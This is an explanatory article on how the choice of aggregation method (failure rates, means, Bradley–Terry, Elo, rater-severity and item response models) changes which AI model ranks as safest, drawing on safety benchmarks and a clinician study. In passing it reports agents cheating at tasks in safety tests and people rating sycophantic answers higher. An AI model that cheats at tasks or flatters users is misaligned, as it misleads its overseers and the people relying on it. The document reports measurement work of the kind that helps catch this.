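# How the method of combining ratings changes which AI model ranks as safest

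## From ratings to a safety ranking

A safety ranking orders AI models by how rarely or how mildly their answers and actions cause harm. Most of these models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Evaluators cannot observe a model's safety directly, so they send it prompts and have people or other AI systems judge each answer. They then use an aggregation method, a rule that combines the judgements into one score or rank per model. *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), from the developer Anthropic, explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on tests someone built. Such tests measure how likely a model is to cause or contribute to harm, and how severe that harm is, rather than how skilled the model is.

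Public rankings differ in what they compute. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, ranks models separately on each test in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, for example by the share of runs in which an AI agent cheated at its task. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) averages results from six tests of high-risk behaviour into a single Risk Index, introduced in its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. Arena, a website where visitors vote between two models' answers, computes its leaderboards from those votes with the Bradley–Terry model, described below. Its main leaderboards measure general preference, not safety, but researchers have used the votes to compare aggregation methods on real data.

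### Three kinds of judgement

The most common safety rating labels each answer either safe or unsafe. A model's failure rate is the share of its answers that judges label unsafe. A benchmark is a set of test prompts with a scoring rule. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on the share of answers that fell into one of two such categories.

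Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness* leaderboard, which the company retired in January 2025, used 1,000 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. Ten full-time red-teamers (people who attack a model to find out where it fails) wrote the prompts and judged the answers one at a time, and a second annotator reviewed each rating. An answer counted as "high harm" only if three safety specialists examined it independently and agreed. The ranking used only the high-harm count, so an answer with a milder fault, such as gratuitous violence, counted the same as a harmless one.

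Grading each answer on a scale, perhaps from 1 to 5 or from A to F, keeps some of that lost detail. Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of 210 benchmarks distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those justified the levels on any principle. It is often unclear whether the step from 1 to 2 represents as much harm as the step from 4 to 5, yet an average treats the steps as equal. Some benchmarks drop the scale before ranking models. AIR 2024, a benchmark based on government regulations and company policies, gives an answer 0 for harmful compliance, 0.5 for something ambiguous and 1 for a refusal. Its main measure is the percentage of answers that scored 1, which counts ambiguous answers the same as harmful ones.

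In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two models' answers to the same prompt and picks the better or safer one, or declares a tie. The recorded data can be minimal. The basic example in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the software behind Arena's leaderboards, loads three columns: the first model, the second model and the winner. It doesn't include the prompt or how bad the losing answer was. If both answers were dangerous, one may still be recorded as a win.

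Invented records of the three kinds might look like this:

| Kind of data | Prompt | Model | Judge | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on a scale | Which cleaning products are unsafe to mix? | Model A | Rater 17, a toxicologist | 4 out of 5 for safety |
| Safe/unsafe verdict | A request for a fraudulent bank email | Model B | AI judge | Unsafe |
| Pairwise comparison | How much of a painkiller can I take? | Models A and B | Website visitor | A is safer |

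The judges vary as much as the formats, as the second-to-last column suggests. Arena uses a crowd of volunteers. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of medical uses, used clinicians, who compared answers and scored them for harmlessness and accuracy. Many newer evaluations use an AI judge, a language model instructed to label other models' answers, because it costs little and can label every answer.

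How well an AI judge can stand in for a person depends on the task. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compared an AI judge with native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese on about 100 pairs of answers per language. Excluding pairs that either the judge or the human called a tie, the two chose the same winner 88 to 93% of the time. That is good agreement, but it comes from a single annotator per language, and the annotators were choosing the more helpful answer, not the safer one.

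Two AI judges can also disagree about how harmful the same answers are. *KSAFE-MM* (2026), a Korean benchmark that combines images and text, used two judges to rate twelve models. On one of its two prompt sets, GPT-5 nano put the average failure rate at 33.1% and Qwen3-235B put it at 24.0%. On the other set, Qwen3-235B was slightly stricter, at 23.3% against 21.4%. A rater's tendency to give lower safety scores than other raters to the same answers is called rater severity. It has little effect on a ranking when the same judges rate every model, but if the stricter judge rates one model more often than the others, that model's score falls for reasons unrelated to its behaviour.

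### Score, rank and confidence interval

An aggregation method gives each model a score, such as a failure rate of 2%. Sorting the models by score gives each one a rank, but ranks don't show how far apart the scores are. On Scale AI's leaderboard, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked first with 8 high-harm answers in 1,000 and Llama 3.1 405B ranked second with 10, a difference of 2 answers. Mistral Large ranked seventh with 37 and GPT-4o ranked eighth with 67, a difference of 30.

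A confidence interval is a range around a score that accounts for chance in which prompts were sampled, since a different sample would have produced a somewhat different score. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. Many safety benchmarks don't report confidence intervals. Yu and colleagues point to AIR 2024, which reports an 89% refusal rate without one. Scale AI did report margins, and they were wide, at 8 plus or minus 8 for the leader and 67 plus or minus 17 for the model in last place.

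Intervals around scores also give each model a rank interval, the range of ranks it could hold. Arena publishes one for every model under the name "rank spread". A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval is better than its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose best value is better than its worst value. Under this rule, six of Scale AI's eight models could be first, and the nominal leader could be as low as sixth.

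Even a narrow interval reflects only one aggregation method. It describes how much the score might change if the evaluators collected new data and processed it the same way, but not how much it would change if they applied a different method to the data they already had.

### Four ways to combine the judgements

The mean of raters is the average of the scores that raters gave a model's answers. Averaging verdicts gives a failure rate, and averaging pairwise comparisons gives a win rate, the share of its comparisons that a model won. These averages don't adjust for who rated a model or which other models it was compared with.

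The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, adjusts for the strength of each system's opponents. It gives each system a single strength score, and the difference between two scores determines the probability that one system beats the other. Fitting the model finds the scores that best explain all the comparisons together, so a system that faced stronger opponents does not rank lower merely because it lost more often.

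Elo ratings come from chess, where the United States Chess Federation adopted them in 1960. Each model has a score that changes after every comparison, and it changes more when the result is less expected. Because the updates happen one at a time, the same votes in a different order can produce different ratings. Arena first used Elo, then switched to Bradley–Terry in December 2023, according to Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips*.

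Shrinkage pulls a score that rests on little data toward the average of a wider group of models. The strength of the pull depends on the prior strength, which is the number of observations the group average counts as. Suppose model A failed on none of 20 prompts, model B failed on 4 of 1,000, and the group's average failure rate is 3%. The raw failure rates are 0% and 0.4%, so A ranks as safer. With a prior strength of 100 observations, the rates become 2.5% and about 0.6%, so B ranks as safer.

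Bradley–Terry and Elo need pairwise comparisons, whereas averaging works on any of the three kinds of data. An analyst can add shrinkage to any of the other three methods.

### Why safety data are thin and uneven

Safety data rarely include thousands of answers from every model to the same prompts, rated by the same judges. If they did, there would be much less to argue about. The first reason they don't is the pace of releases. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* recorded eight additions to the web search leaderboard on 13 October 2026 alone. New models have had less time to collect votes than those that arrived months earlier.

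In *Ranking Unraveled*, Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2024) used a copy of Arena's data with 244,978 comparisons among 57 models. The number of comparisons per model ranged from 954 to 30,416. Even an equal division among the 1,596 possible pairs would have left only about 150 comparisons per pair. They found that Bradley–Terry can rank a new model too high when the model wins most of a short run of comparisons. Arena's current software includes a reweighting step for models with fewer comparisons.

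Some of the unevenness is deliberate, because human judgements cost money and it is wasteful to collect more of them for a pair whose winner is already obvious. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) proposes an algorithm that sorts the models much as a computer sorts a list. At each step it chooses two models to compare and gathers judgements on that pair until the evidence supports a clear winner. Close pairs therefore get many judgements, lopsided pairs get few, and some pairs are never compared. This is a sensible way to save money, but anyone who later computes a simple win rate from the records will be comparing models that faced very different opponents.

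Raters also see different prompts. In an example from the same paper, raters prefer a model's answers 90% of the time on one prompt and 60% of the time on another, so its win rate is 75% if the two prompts count equally. If three quarters of the judgements had fallen on the first prompt, the pooled win rate would have been 82.5%, even though the model was the same. The mix of prompts also varied between models in *Preferred, Not Safer*. Clinicians in each specialty chose models that suited their own work, and some models, including ones that handle images, got complex cases more often. The study therefore warns against treating its ranking as definitive.

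A model may also have no results at all for some tests. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) cited a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018. Developers and evaluators had used only 12 of them on state-of-the-art models by March 2024. In response, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues ran 24 models through the same five benchmarks. Coverage remains uneven in newer work. Gray Swan lists 54 models on its test of safeguards against chemical weapons and 20 on its test of cheating, and it has 16 results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra but 8 for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

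The better models are hard to rank because they seldom fail. In Gray Swan's cheating test, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and its sibling GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. A model with a true failure rate of 0.8% has about a 45% chance of getting through 100 independent runs without a failure, and at 1.1% the chance is still 33%. A hundred runs could therefore easily put the two in the wrong order or leave them tied at zero. Running many more tests helps. Gray Swan's November 2026 attack competition collected 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded, but few evaluators have anything like that many, especially when experts must read every answer.

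### When the method decides

The best direct comparison so far of how aggregation methods rank models from the same judgements concerns general preference rather than safety. Daynauth and colleagues ran several methods on the Arena votes and on a much more even set of 2,858 comparisons, in which each of 11 models appeared between 501 and 529 times. They measured agreement between orderings by rank correlation, where 1 means an identical order. Bradley–Terry and simple win rate agreed at 0.98 on the even set and 0.91 on the Arena data. Agreement between Bradley–Terry and Glicko, a relative of Elo that also tracks how uncertain each rating is, fell further, from 0.99 to 0.81. Bradley–Terry and Elo agreed about equally well on both sets, at 0.95 and 0.94. Uneven data can evidently make the methods' rankings differ more, though not for every pair of methods. A correlation across a whole list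 also doesn't show whether the methods agreed on which model came first.

In at least one case, the choice of rule hardly mattered for safety verdicts. *KSAFE-MM* tried four rules for combining its two AI judges' verdicts. The average failure rate changed with the rule, but all four rules identified the same most and least vulnerable models on each prompt set.

Other studies changed the judgements themselves rather than the method of combining them. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) gave an AI judge twelve differently worded sets of instructions and had it label the same answers from six models. The safest and least safe models kept their places, but the four between them sometimes swapped. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) ranked 13 models under varying benchmarks and scoring set-ups. One mid-ranked finance model ranged over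 nine positions, while Gemma-2-IT always stayed among the three safest but did not always come first. Neither result isolates the effect of the aggregation method, but both suggest looking for it among models with nearly equal failure rates, because a small change can reorder them. The leading models in a safety ranking are often that close.

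## Deciding what "safest" means before combining scores

Before choosing an aggregation method, an evaluator has to decide what the ranking should measure. The "safest" model could be the one whose answers people choose most often, the one with the highest average safety score, or the one that gives the fewest dangerous answers. These can be three different models, even when the same raters judged all the answers.

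### Three rankings from one group of clinicians

The clearest example comes from medicine. MOOVE (Massive Open Online Validation and Evaluation) is a platform where clinicians compare and score models' answers to medical questions. *Preferred, Not Safer*, published in August 2026 by researchers at the Swiss university EPFL, analysed 26,804 pairwise comparisons from the platform, made by at least 736 clinicians in more than 28 countries. The prompts covered 76 specialties and ranged from one-line questions to long patient histories.

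The clinicians compared answers without knowing which models had written them. They also scored each answer from -2 to +2 on several criteria, including harmlessness and accuracy. A score of -2 means the answer is dangerous or seriously misleading, -1 means it has notable problems that could mislead someone, 0 means it is mixed, +1 means it is good with minor issues, and +2 means it is strong. The study counts any score of -1 or below as a failure.

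Each model therefore has a Bradley–Terry preference score, a mean harmlessness score and a harmlessness failure rate. The study gives all three for twelve models from 2024 and 2025. Ranks are in brackets.

| Model | Preference score | Mean harmlessness | Harmlessness failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.82 (1) | 0.82 (9) | 18.0% (12) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 (2) | 0.92 (5) | 7.2% (3) |
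| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.41 (3) | 1.16 (2) | 5.0% (1) |
| GPT-5 | 0.33 (4) | 0.87 (6=) | 14.5% (5) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.23 (5) | 0.87 (6=) | 14.9% (7) |
| Pixtral Large | 0.15 (6) | 0.73 (11) | 15.7% (9=) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.02 (7) | 0.74 (10) | 15.6% (8) |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.01 (8) | 1.05 (3) | 9.2% (4) |
| Qwen-VL Max | -0.08 (9) | 0.58 (12) | 17.7% (11) |
| Llama 3.3 70B Meditron | -0.25 (10) | 0.93 (4) | 14.8% (6) |
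| Llama 3.3 70B | -0.53 (11) | 1.19 (1) | 6.8% (2) |
| GPT-4o | -0.70 (12) | 0.83 (8) | 15.7% (9=) |

GPT-OSS-120B comes first by preference, ninth by mean harmlessness and last by failure rate. Llama 3.3 70B has the best mean but ranks eleventh by preference, and DeepSeek-Chat has the lowest failure rate.

The mean and the failure rate summarise the same harmlessness scores, so any difference between the two rankings comes only from how the scores are summarised. The rankings are mostly similar, with a rank correlation of about 0.89. They differ on first place, but Llama and DeepSeek have such close means that their confidence intervals overlap.

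Clinicians were also answering a different question when they gave a preference than when they judged safety. A clinician choosing the better answer considers everything that makes it useful, not just whether it could hurt someone. In this table, the preference ranking is almost unrelated to either safety ranking, with rank correlations within 0.07 of zero. *Preferred, Not Safer* reports a correlation of -0.64 between preference and failure rate beside one of its charts, but the numbers in its table don't reproduce it.

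This could matter to a hospital choosing between the top two models, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their preference intervals overlap, so clinicians liked them about equally, but GPT-OSS failed on harmlessness two and a half times as often as Gemini.

### When a mean hides dangerous answers

An average lets very good answers cancel out dangerous ones. Suppose model A scores +1 on every answer, so its mean is 1.0. Model B scores +2 on 80% of its answers and -2, the score for a dangerous answer, on the other 20%. B's mean is 1.2, so it ranks above A and every model in the EPFL study.

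The study contains a milder real case. Llama 3.3 70B Meditron, a version of Llama trained further on medical material, has a slightly higher mean than Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.93 against 0.92) but about twice the failure rate (14.8% against 7.2%). Meditron's other answers scored higher than Gemini's, which offset its additional failures in the mean.

Taking the mean also treats the steps of the scale as equal. Happiness researchers face the same problem with survey answers. *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (2019) gives the condition under which the order of two means stays the same however the steps are spaced, as long as better answers still get higher numbers. For safety scores, the condition is that one model does at least as well as the other at every cut-off. Its share of answers at -2 must be no higher than the other model's, its share at -1 or below must be no higher, and so on up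 the scale. Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance.

A model that dominates another can't have the higher failure rate. So if one model has the better mean and the other has the lower failure rate, neither dominates, and some other spacing of the scale would reverse the means. The size of the change needed varies a lot. DeepSeek-Chat overtakes Llama 3.3 70B on the mean only if every failing answer loses about 1.7 additional points, a large change on a five-point scale. Gemini 2.5 Flash overtakes Meditron with an additional deduction of about 0.13 points, so it ranks ahead if failures deserve even slightly more weight than the scale gives them.

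This problem extends beyond medicine and happiness. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) examined results in leading economics journals and concluded that any concept measured on this type of scale is vulnerable to such reversals.

One alternative is to compare the whole distribution of scores. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2023) measures how far each model falls short of dominating the others and ranks the model with the smallest shortfall first. *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* suggests ranking by medians instead. The median may work for happiness, but it is a poor choice for safety because it stays the same however bad the worst tenth of answers are.

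The failure rate is simpler and usually closer to what people mean by "safe", but it treats -1 and -2 as the same, so a model with many misleading answers can look worse than one with a few potentially fatal ones. It also needs a lot of data. An evaluator would need roughly 1,300 independent ratings of each model to distinguish DeepSeek's 5.0% from Llama's 6.8% with 95% confidence. When data is sparse, it makes sense to report the mean, the failure rate and the share of answers rated -2 together, since a ranking based only on the share of -2 ratings would be mostly noise.

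### What counts as a failure

A failure rate also depends on which kinds of harm the raters look for. An answer can be harmful because of what it recommends or because of what it leaves out, such as a test that would have caught a serious illness. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) presents a medical benchmark that counts both. It uses 100 cases based on real requests from doctors to specialists, for which physicians rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm. Every system in the main comparison answered the same cases.

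Following the models' advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The researchers also scored a hypothetical adviser that recommended nothing, and it could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. A benchmark that counted only dangerous recommendations would have ranked that adviser first.

NOHARM also deals with the equal-steps problem by giving mild, moderate and severe harms weights of 1, 8 and 24 in its main score. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians who rated the action agreed that it was. The researchers chose these weights by trying a grid of options and taking the lowest ones at which small changes barely affected the ranking. That makes the ranking stable, but it isn't evidence that a severe error is 24 times as bad as a mild one.

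### Why people prefer answers that aren't safer

Refusals are the simplest case in which preference and safety diverge. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed almost 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. Answers that refused a request on ethical grounds won 8% of their comparisons, while normal answers won 36%. Users were more forgiving when the request was clearly harmful. But refusing raises a model's score on a benchmark such as AIR 2024, which gives full marks for refusals. People may also reward flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality, although such answers could impair their judgement.

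Refusals can't explain the EPFL results, because the models rarely refused and refusing had almost no effect on the votes. To find out what mattered, the researchers tried to predict each vote from different sets of features of the two answers. They measured the fit with a pseudo-R², which is 0 when the features don't help and approaches 1 as the predictions become perfect. The clinicians' accuracy and harmlessness scores gave 0.551, while length combined with their clarity and completeness scores gave 0.588. All the features together gave 0.731.

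*Preferred, Not Safer* concludes that "surface" features explain slightly more of the preference than safety does, but the figures support only a weaker conclusion.

Clear and complete answers also tend to be accurate, so the two groups of features overlap heavily, and the fit can't be cleanly attributed to either one. Completeness is also hard to call superficial in medicine. If most severe errors are omissions, as the NOHARM results suggest, a clinician who prefers the more complete answer is often choosing the safer one.

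Clinicians' own explanations are consistent with this. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,571 votes on a similar platform, 153 of them with a written reason. Clinicians mentioned depth and detail in about a third of the reasons and accuracy in about a fifth. Few voters gave reasons, so these proportions are rough.

### Consistent votes, unrelated rankings

Preference and safety produce very different rankings, even though clinicians seldom preferred the answer they had scored as more harmful. The EPFL researchers checked 5,162 comparisons in which the same clinician had voted and had scored both answers for harmlessness. The clinician chose the answer they had scored as less harmful in 54.0% of comparisons and the more harmful one in 4.0%. In the remaining 42.0%, the two answers tied on harmlessness.

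The ties are part of the explanation, because when two answers are equally harmless, voters have to choose on other grounds, and a model that is consistently clearer or more thorough will win those votes. The 5,162 comparisons are also only about a fifth of the total, and the rest may differ.

The other likely explanation is that the models answered different cases, as *Preferred, Not Safer* itself warns. A vote compares two answers to the same case, whereas a failure rate pools answers to whatever cases a model happened to get. An invented example shows how much this can matter:

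| Cases | Winner and score | Loser and score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hard cases | Model A, -1 | Model B, -2 |
| 100 easy cases | Model B, +2 | Model C, +1 |

Every vote here goes to the less harmful answer. Ranking the models by wins gives the order A, B, C. Both safety measures, mean score and failure rate, give the reverse order. The mean scores are -1 for A, 0 for B and +1 for C, and the failure rates are 100%, 50% and 0%.

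The real cases differed enough for something like this to happen. Clinicians judged 31.2% of answers in pathology to be harmful, but only 1.4% in reproductive health. A model that failed at exactly those rates would have an overall failure rate of 16.3% if its cases were split evenly between the two specialties, but 4.4% if a tenth came from pathology and the rest from reproductive health. Changing only the mix of cases would shift its failure rate by nearly as much as the gap between the best and worst models in the study.

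The results show signs of this. Five of the twelve models read images of heart traces (ECGs), on which errors were very common, and these models have the five highest failure rates for accuracy. Hospitals also used the platform for their own purposes. At CHUV, the university hospital in Lausanne, 241 clinicians wrote more than 3,700 cases to help adapt and assess one medical model.

Images can't explain GPT-OSS-120B's result, though, since the study has no image results for it and it still has the highest harmlessness failure rate. It may have received harder written cases, or it may be more harmful, and the published totals don't show which. To find out, the researchers would need to compare models on the cases they had in common, or give every model the same cases, as NOHARM does. Until someone does that, the vote-level figures are better evidence about clinicians' preferences than the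 mismatch between the rankings. Those figures suggest that clinicians usually choose the less harmful answer when they see a difference, but often see none.

### Flipping the contradictory votes

The EPFL researchers also propose a way to include safety in the preference ranking. When a clinician prefers answer A but has scored answer B higher on harmlessness or accuracy, the researchers change the vote to a win for B. They then refit the Bradley–Terry model to the edited votes, which moves several of the more cautious models up and some of the more persuasive ones down.

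The method has an advantage over comparing failure rates because each vote still compares two answers to the same case. It would also flip at most 6.1% of the comparisons the researchers checked, since contradictions made up 4.0% of votes for harmlessness and 2.1% for accuracy. Even that few flips can reorder models that are nearly tied. If A beats B by 53 votes to 47 and six of A's wins flip, B leads 53 to 47.

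But flipping doesn't fix most of the problem. When two answers tie on both safety criteria, the original vote stands, even if the clinician chose the winner for its length or layout. A vote also flips regardless of the size of the difference, so scores of +2 and +1, both acceptable, are treated the same as +2 and -2.

The rule also has the odd effect of reversing the clinician's vote whenever the two criteria conflict. Suppose A is more harmless and B is more accurate. If the clinician votes for A, the rule flips the vote because B is more accurate, and if the clinician votes for B, the rule flips it because A is more harmless.

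A second clinician might well have given different safety scores and so flipped different votes. *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement on 1,325 MOOVE pairs that two or more clinicians had reviewed, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.223 for the overall choice. Even among the 576 pairs on which every reviewer made the same overall choice, it was only 0.306 for which answer was safer, the lowest of five criteria. *Preferred, Not Safer* describes agreement on harmlessness as moderate, so the estimates differ.

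A cleaner approach would be to leave the preference votes unchanged and build a separate ranking from the harmlessness scores. In each pair, the answer with the higher score would win, and equal scores would count as a tie. This would keep each comparison within a single case and avoid combining preference and harmlessness in one number. However, 42% of pairs would be ties, so the ranking would depend heavily on how the aggregation method handles them. It would also need a failure rate beside it to show whether the winning model was safe enough to use.

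## Averaging raters' scores

An evaluator who ranks models by safety scores rather than preferences will usually start by averaging the scores. If a model received n scores, x₁ to xₙ, the mean of raters and its standard error are:

mean = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

standard error = s / √n

Here s is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread around the mean. The standard error estimates how much the mean would typically vary from one sample to another, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the mean. If verdicts are coded 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe, the mean is the failure rate p, and s is √(p(1 − p)). A failure rate of 5% from 100 verdicts therefore has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points.

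### Why repeated scores count for less

Dividing by √n is correct only if the scores are independent. Scores for several answers to the same prompt aren't, because a prompt that gets a harmful answer once will probably get one again. If each prompt has m scores and the correlation between them is r, the variance of the mean (the square of its standard error) is 1 + (m − 1)r times what it would be with independent scores. With ten answers per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, this factor is 5.5, so 1,000 scores carry about as much information as 182 independent ones.

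Scores from one rater are not independent, because they all share that rater's severity. If R raters each score an equal part of a model's n answers, the variance of the mean is roughly the variance in severity between raters divided by R, plus the remaining variance divided by n. Collecting more answers from the same raters shrinks only the second part.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve AI judges score student essays several times each. Averaging one judge's repeated scores made the result more stable, but in most tests the average was still less accurate than a trained human.

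An evaluator can get a more accurate standard error by resampling whole groups of scores. Sunkavalli resampled essays at random 1,000 times, keeping each essay's scores together, and recalculated the judges' severity each time. This also works for prompts, but not for raters when there are only two.

### How a lenient rater can reverse the order

In this invented example, a lenient rater scored most of model A's answers and a severe rater scored most of model B's:

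| Rater | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 4.2 (90 answers) | 4.5 (10 answers) |
| Severe | 3.0 (10 answers) | 3.3 (90 answers) |
| Mean of all scores | 4.08 | 3.42 |

Both raters put B ahead by 0.3, yet A's mean is 0.66 higher. If each rater's scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, A's lead is more than seven ordinary standard errors, so a significance test would wrongly indicate, with high confidence, that A is safer. Using the median makes the error larger. If each rater gave every answer from a model the same score, the medians would be 4.2 for A and 3.3 for B, a difference of 0.9.

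The remedy is to estimate each rater's severity along with each model's safety:

score = model's safety − rater's severity + random error

A computer finds the values that best fit all 200 scores. In this example, the severe rater comes out 1.2 points harsher than the lenient one, and B comes out 0.3 points safer than A. With the two severities set 0.6 points above and below their average, the adjusted scores are 3.6 for A and 3.9 for B.

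The adjustment can't recover all the information lost to the uneven split. B's lead has a standard error of about 0.12, compared with 0.07 if each rater had scored 50 answers from each model. The 200 scores estimate that lead only as precisely as 72 evenly divided scores would.

### Which answers raters need to share

If the lenient rater had scored only A and the severe rater only B, no calculation could show how much of A's 0.9 lead came from safer answers and how much from a more lenient rater. Raters don't all have to score every model, but their scores must overlap enough to connect all the models. For example, if one rater scores A and B and another scores B and C, A and C can be compared through the two raters' scores for B.

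That link holds only if both raters saw similar answers from B. If one of them got B's answers to the most dangerous prompts, the calculation would count the effect of harder prompts as that rater's severity. It is safer to have raters score some of the same answers.

Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, planned this overlap for 11,143 annotators and 50,070 social media comments. Each annotator labelled 26 comments, six of which came from a shared reference set. Four annotators labelled each of the other comments, in combinations that linked all the annotators into a single network. The shared comments covered the whole range from supportive to genocidal speech, so nobody saw only mild or only extreme comments.

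Their calculation used a many-facet Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, give a version for AI answers:

log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = θ − δ − ρ − τ

P(k) is the probability that a rater gives an answer the score k, and P(k − 1) is the probability of the next score down. θ is the answer's quality, δ is how demanding the criterion is, and ρ is the rater's severity. The last term, τ, is the difficulty of moving from score k − 1 to k, with a separate value for each step and rater. Unlike the simple formula, this one doesn't treat the steps of the scale as equal.

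Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied it to 15 raters' scores for news summaries from 19 sources, most of them versions of OpenAI's models. The language model T5 had the highest raw mean of any model, but two models trained on human feedback ranked above it after the adjustment. One of those two had received many of its scores from unusually severe raters.

The adjustment changed first place here, but the result is not very secure. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish couldn't fit all the sources together, so they fitted each one separately and re-estimated the raters' severity each time. Scores from separate fits may not be comparable. Most raters also scored all 19 summaries of each article they read, so much of the effect of their severity should already have cancelled out in the raw means. The researchers call the result a proof of concept.

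### How much raters differ

The best evidence on how severe raters are in judging safety comes from research on hate speech, where raters judge people's comments rather than AI models' answers. Kennedy and colleagues estimated raters' severity with a reliability of 94%, so most of the variation in the estimates reflected lasting differences between raters rather than noise.

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, placed nine AI models on the same scale. All nine flagged hateful content more readily than the median human annotator. (They use "severity" to mean reluctance to flag, not readiness.) In a wider group of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to flag less, with a correlation of 0.52.

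But a single severity term per rater may be too simple. Sachdeva and Boudol also found that the AI raters' strictness depended on the group a comment targeted in 82 of 126 combinations of rater and group. All nine raters, for example, were stricter than expected about comments targeting Muslims. If a safety test has more such prompts for one model than another, a single severity term won't fully correct the comparison.

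AI judges can differ widely in severity and still look equally good by the usual checks. In Sunkavalli's study of Brazilian exam essays, the harshest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart on a 1,000-point scale, although every judge's correlation with human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation doesn't change if a judge takes the same number of points off every essay. Replacing a judge with a newer version shifted scores by up to 133 points, so an evaluator who upgrades the judge between testing model A and model B could repeat the error in the invented example without noticing. Sunkavalli found that 30 to 100 human-scored essays were enough to correct most of the error that calibration could remove.

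In *Beyond Consensus* (2026), telling AI judges to be strict lowered average scores by 0.75 points on one task and 0.61 on another, but had no statistically significant effect on the rankings in either task. This fits the earlier point that severity matters little when one judge scores every model.

Some differences in raters' strictness may also be worth keeping. In *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*, Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025) asked eight psychiatric clinicians to rate possible answers to ambiguous questions from 0 to 100, and regarded most of the variation in strictness as a legitimate difference in expertise. They still turned the ratings into pairwise comparisons, which largely remove a clinician's general strictness because it affects both answers.

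Careless raters need a different correction from severe ones. In *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026) estimate how often each rater makes an informed choice rather than a guess, and give less weight to those who often guess. This method wouldn't remove severity from scores, because a severe rater can be perfectly consistent.

### Mean, median and majority vote

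When several raters score the same answer, the evaluator can take the median, or middle score, instead of the mean. Scores of 4, 4 and 1 have a mean of 3 and a median of 4. Using the median reduces the influence of one careless or eccentric rater, but also of one who noticed a danger the others missed.

Taking a majority vote on safe/unsafe verdicts can reverse the ranking that averaging them gives. Suppose three judges label every answer from two models, A and B. Exactly one judge flags each of A's answers as unsafe, while all three flag the same 20% of B's answers and nobody flags the rest. On average, 33% of the verdicts on A are unsafe and 20% of those on B, so B looks safer. By majority vote, A's failure rate is 0% and B's is still 20%, so A looks safer.

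The better result depends on why the raters disagree. If A's lone objectors are making random mistakes, the majority vote removes those mistakes. If they are toxicologists reading advice about mixing chemicals, it removes the most valuable verdicts. The objectors may also belong to a different social group from the other raters, and their disagreement can then be lasting rather than accidental.

The choice between mean and median also arises when combining a model's scores across prompts. *Better than Average* (Peyrard, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) compared the two in 296 evaluations of systems that translate, summarise, caption images or hold conversations. The scores came from automatic metrics, not human raters. The mean and median ordered only 4% of pairs of systems differently, but they ranked different systems first in 18% of the evaluations. The mean and Bradley–Terry differed on 9%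 of pairs and on the top system in 40% of evaluations. Larger test sets reduced these differences but didn't eliminate them.

Peyrard and colleagues recommend Bradley–Terry because it compares systems prompt by prompt, so a few extreme scores can't dominate the result. For safety, ignoring extreme scores can be a serious fault. A model that is slightly better on nine prompts and disastrous on the tenth wins nine comparisons out of ten. Peyrard and colleagues respond that if hard cases matter more, a test should contain more of them. That helps when evaluators know which cases a model will handle disastrously, but much safety testing is done to discover those cases.

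### From severe raters to hard prompts

Prompts differ in difficulty much as raters differ in severity, and item response theory handles them in a similar way. It estimates how hard each prompt is to answer safely and how safe each model is from the same set of answers. The simplest version is:

P(safe) = σ(θ − β)

Here θ is the model's safety, β is the prompt's hardness, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The chance of a safe answer is 50% when θ equals β and 88% when θ is 2 points higher than β.

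A model with a safety of 2 would therefore fail half the time on prompts of hardness 2. A less safe model, with a safety of 1, would fail only 12% of the time on prompts of hardness −1. Ranking the two by raw failure rate would put them in the wrong order, but item response theory can correct this if enough other models answered both sets of prompts.

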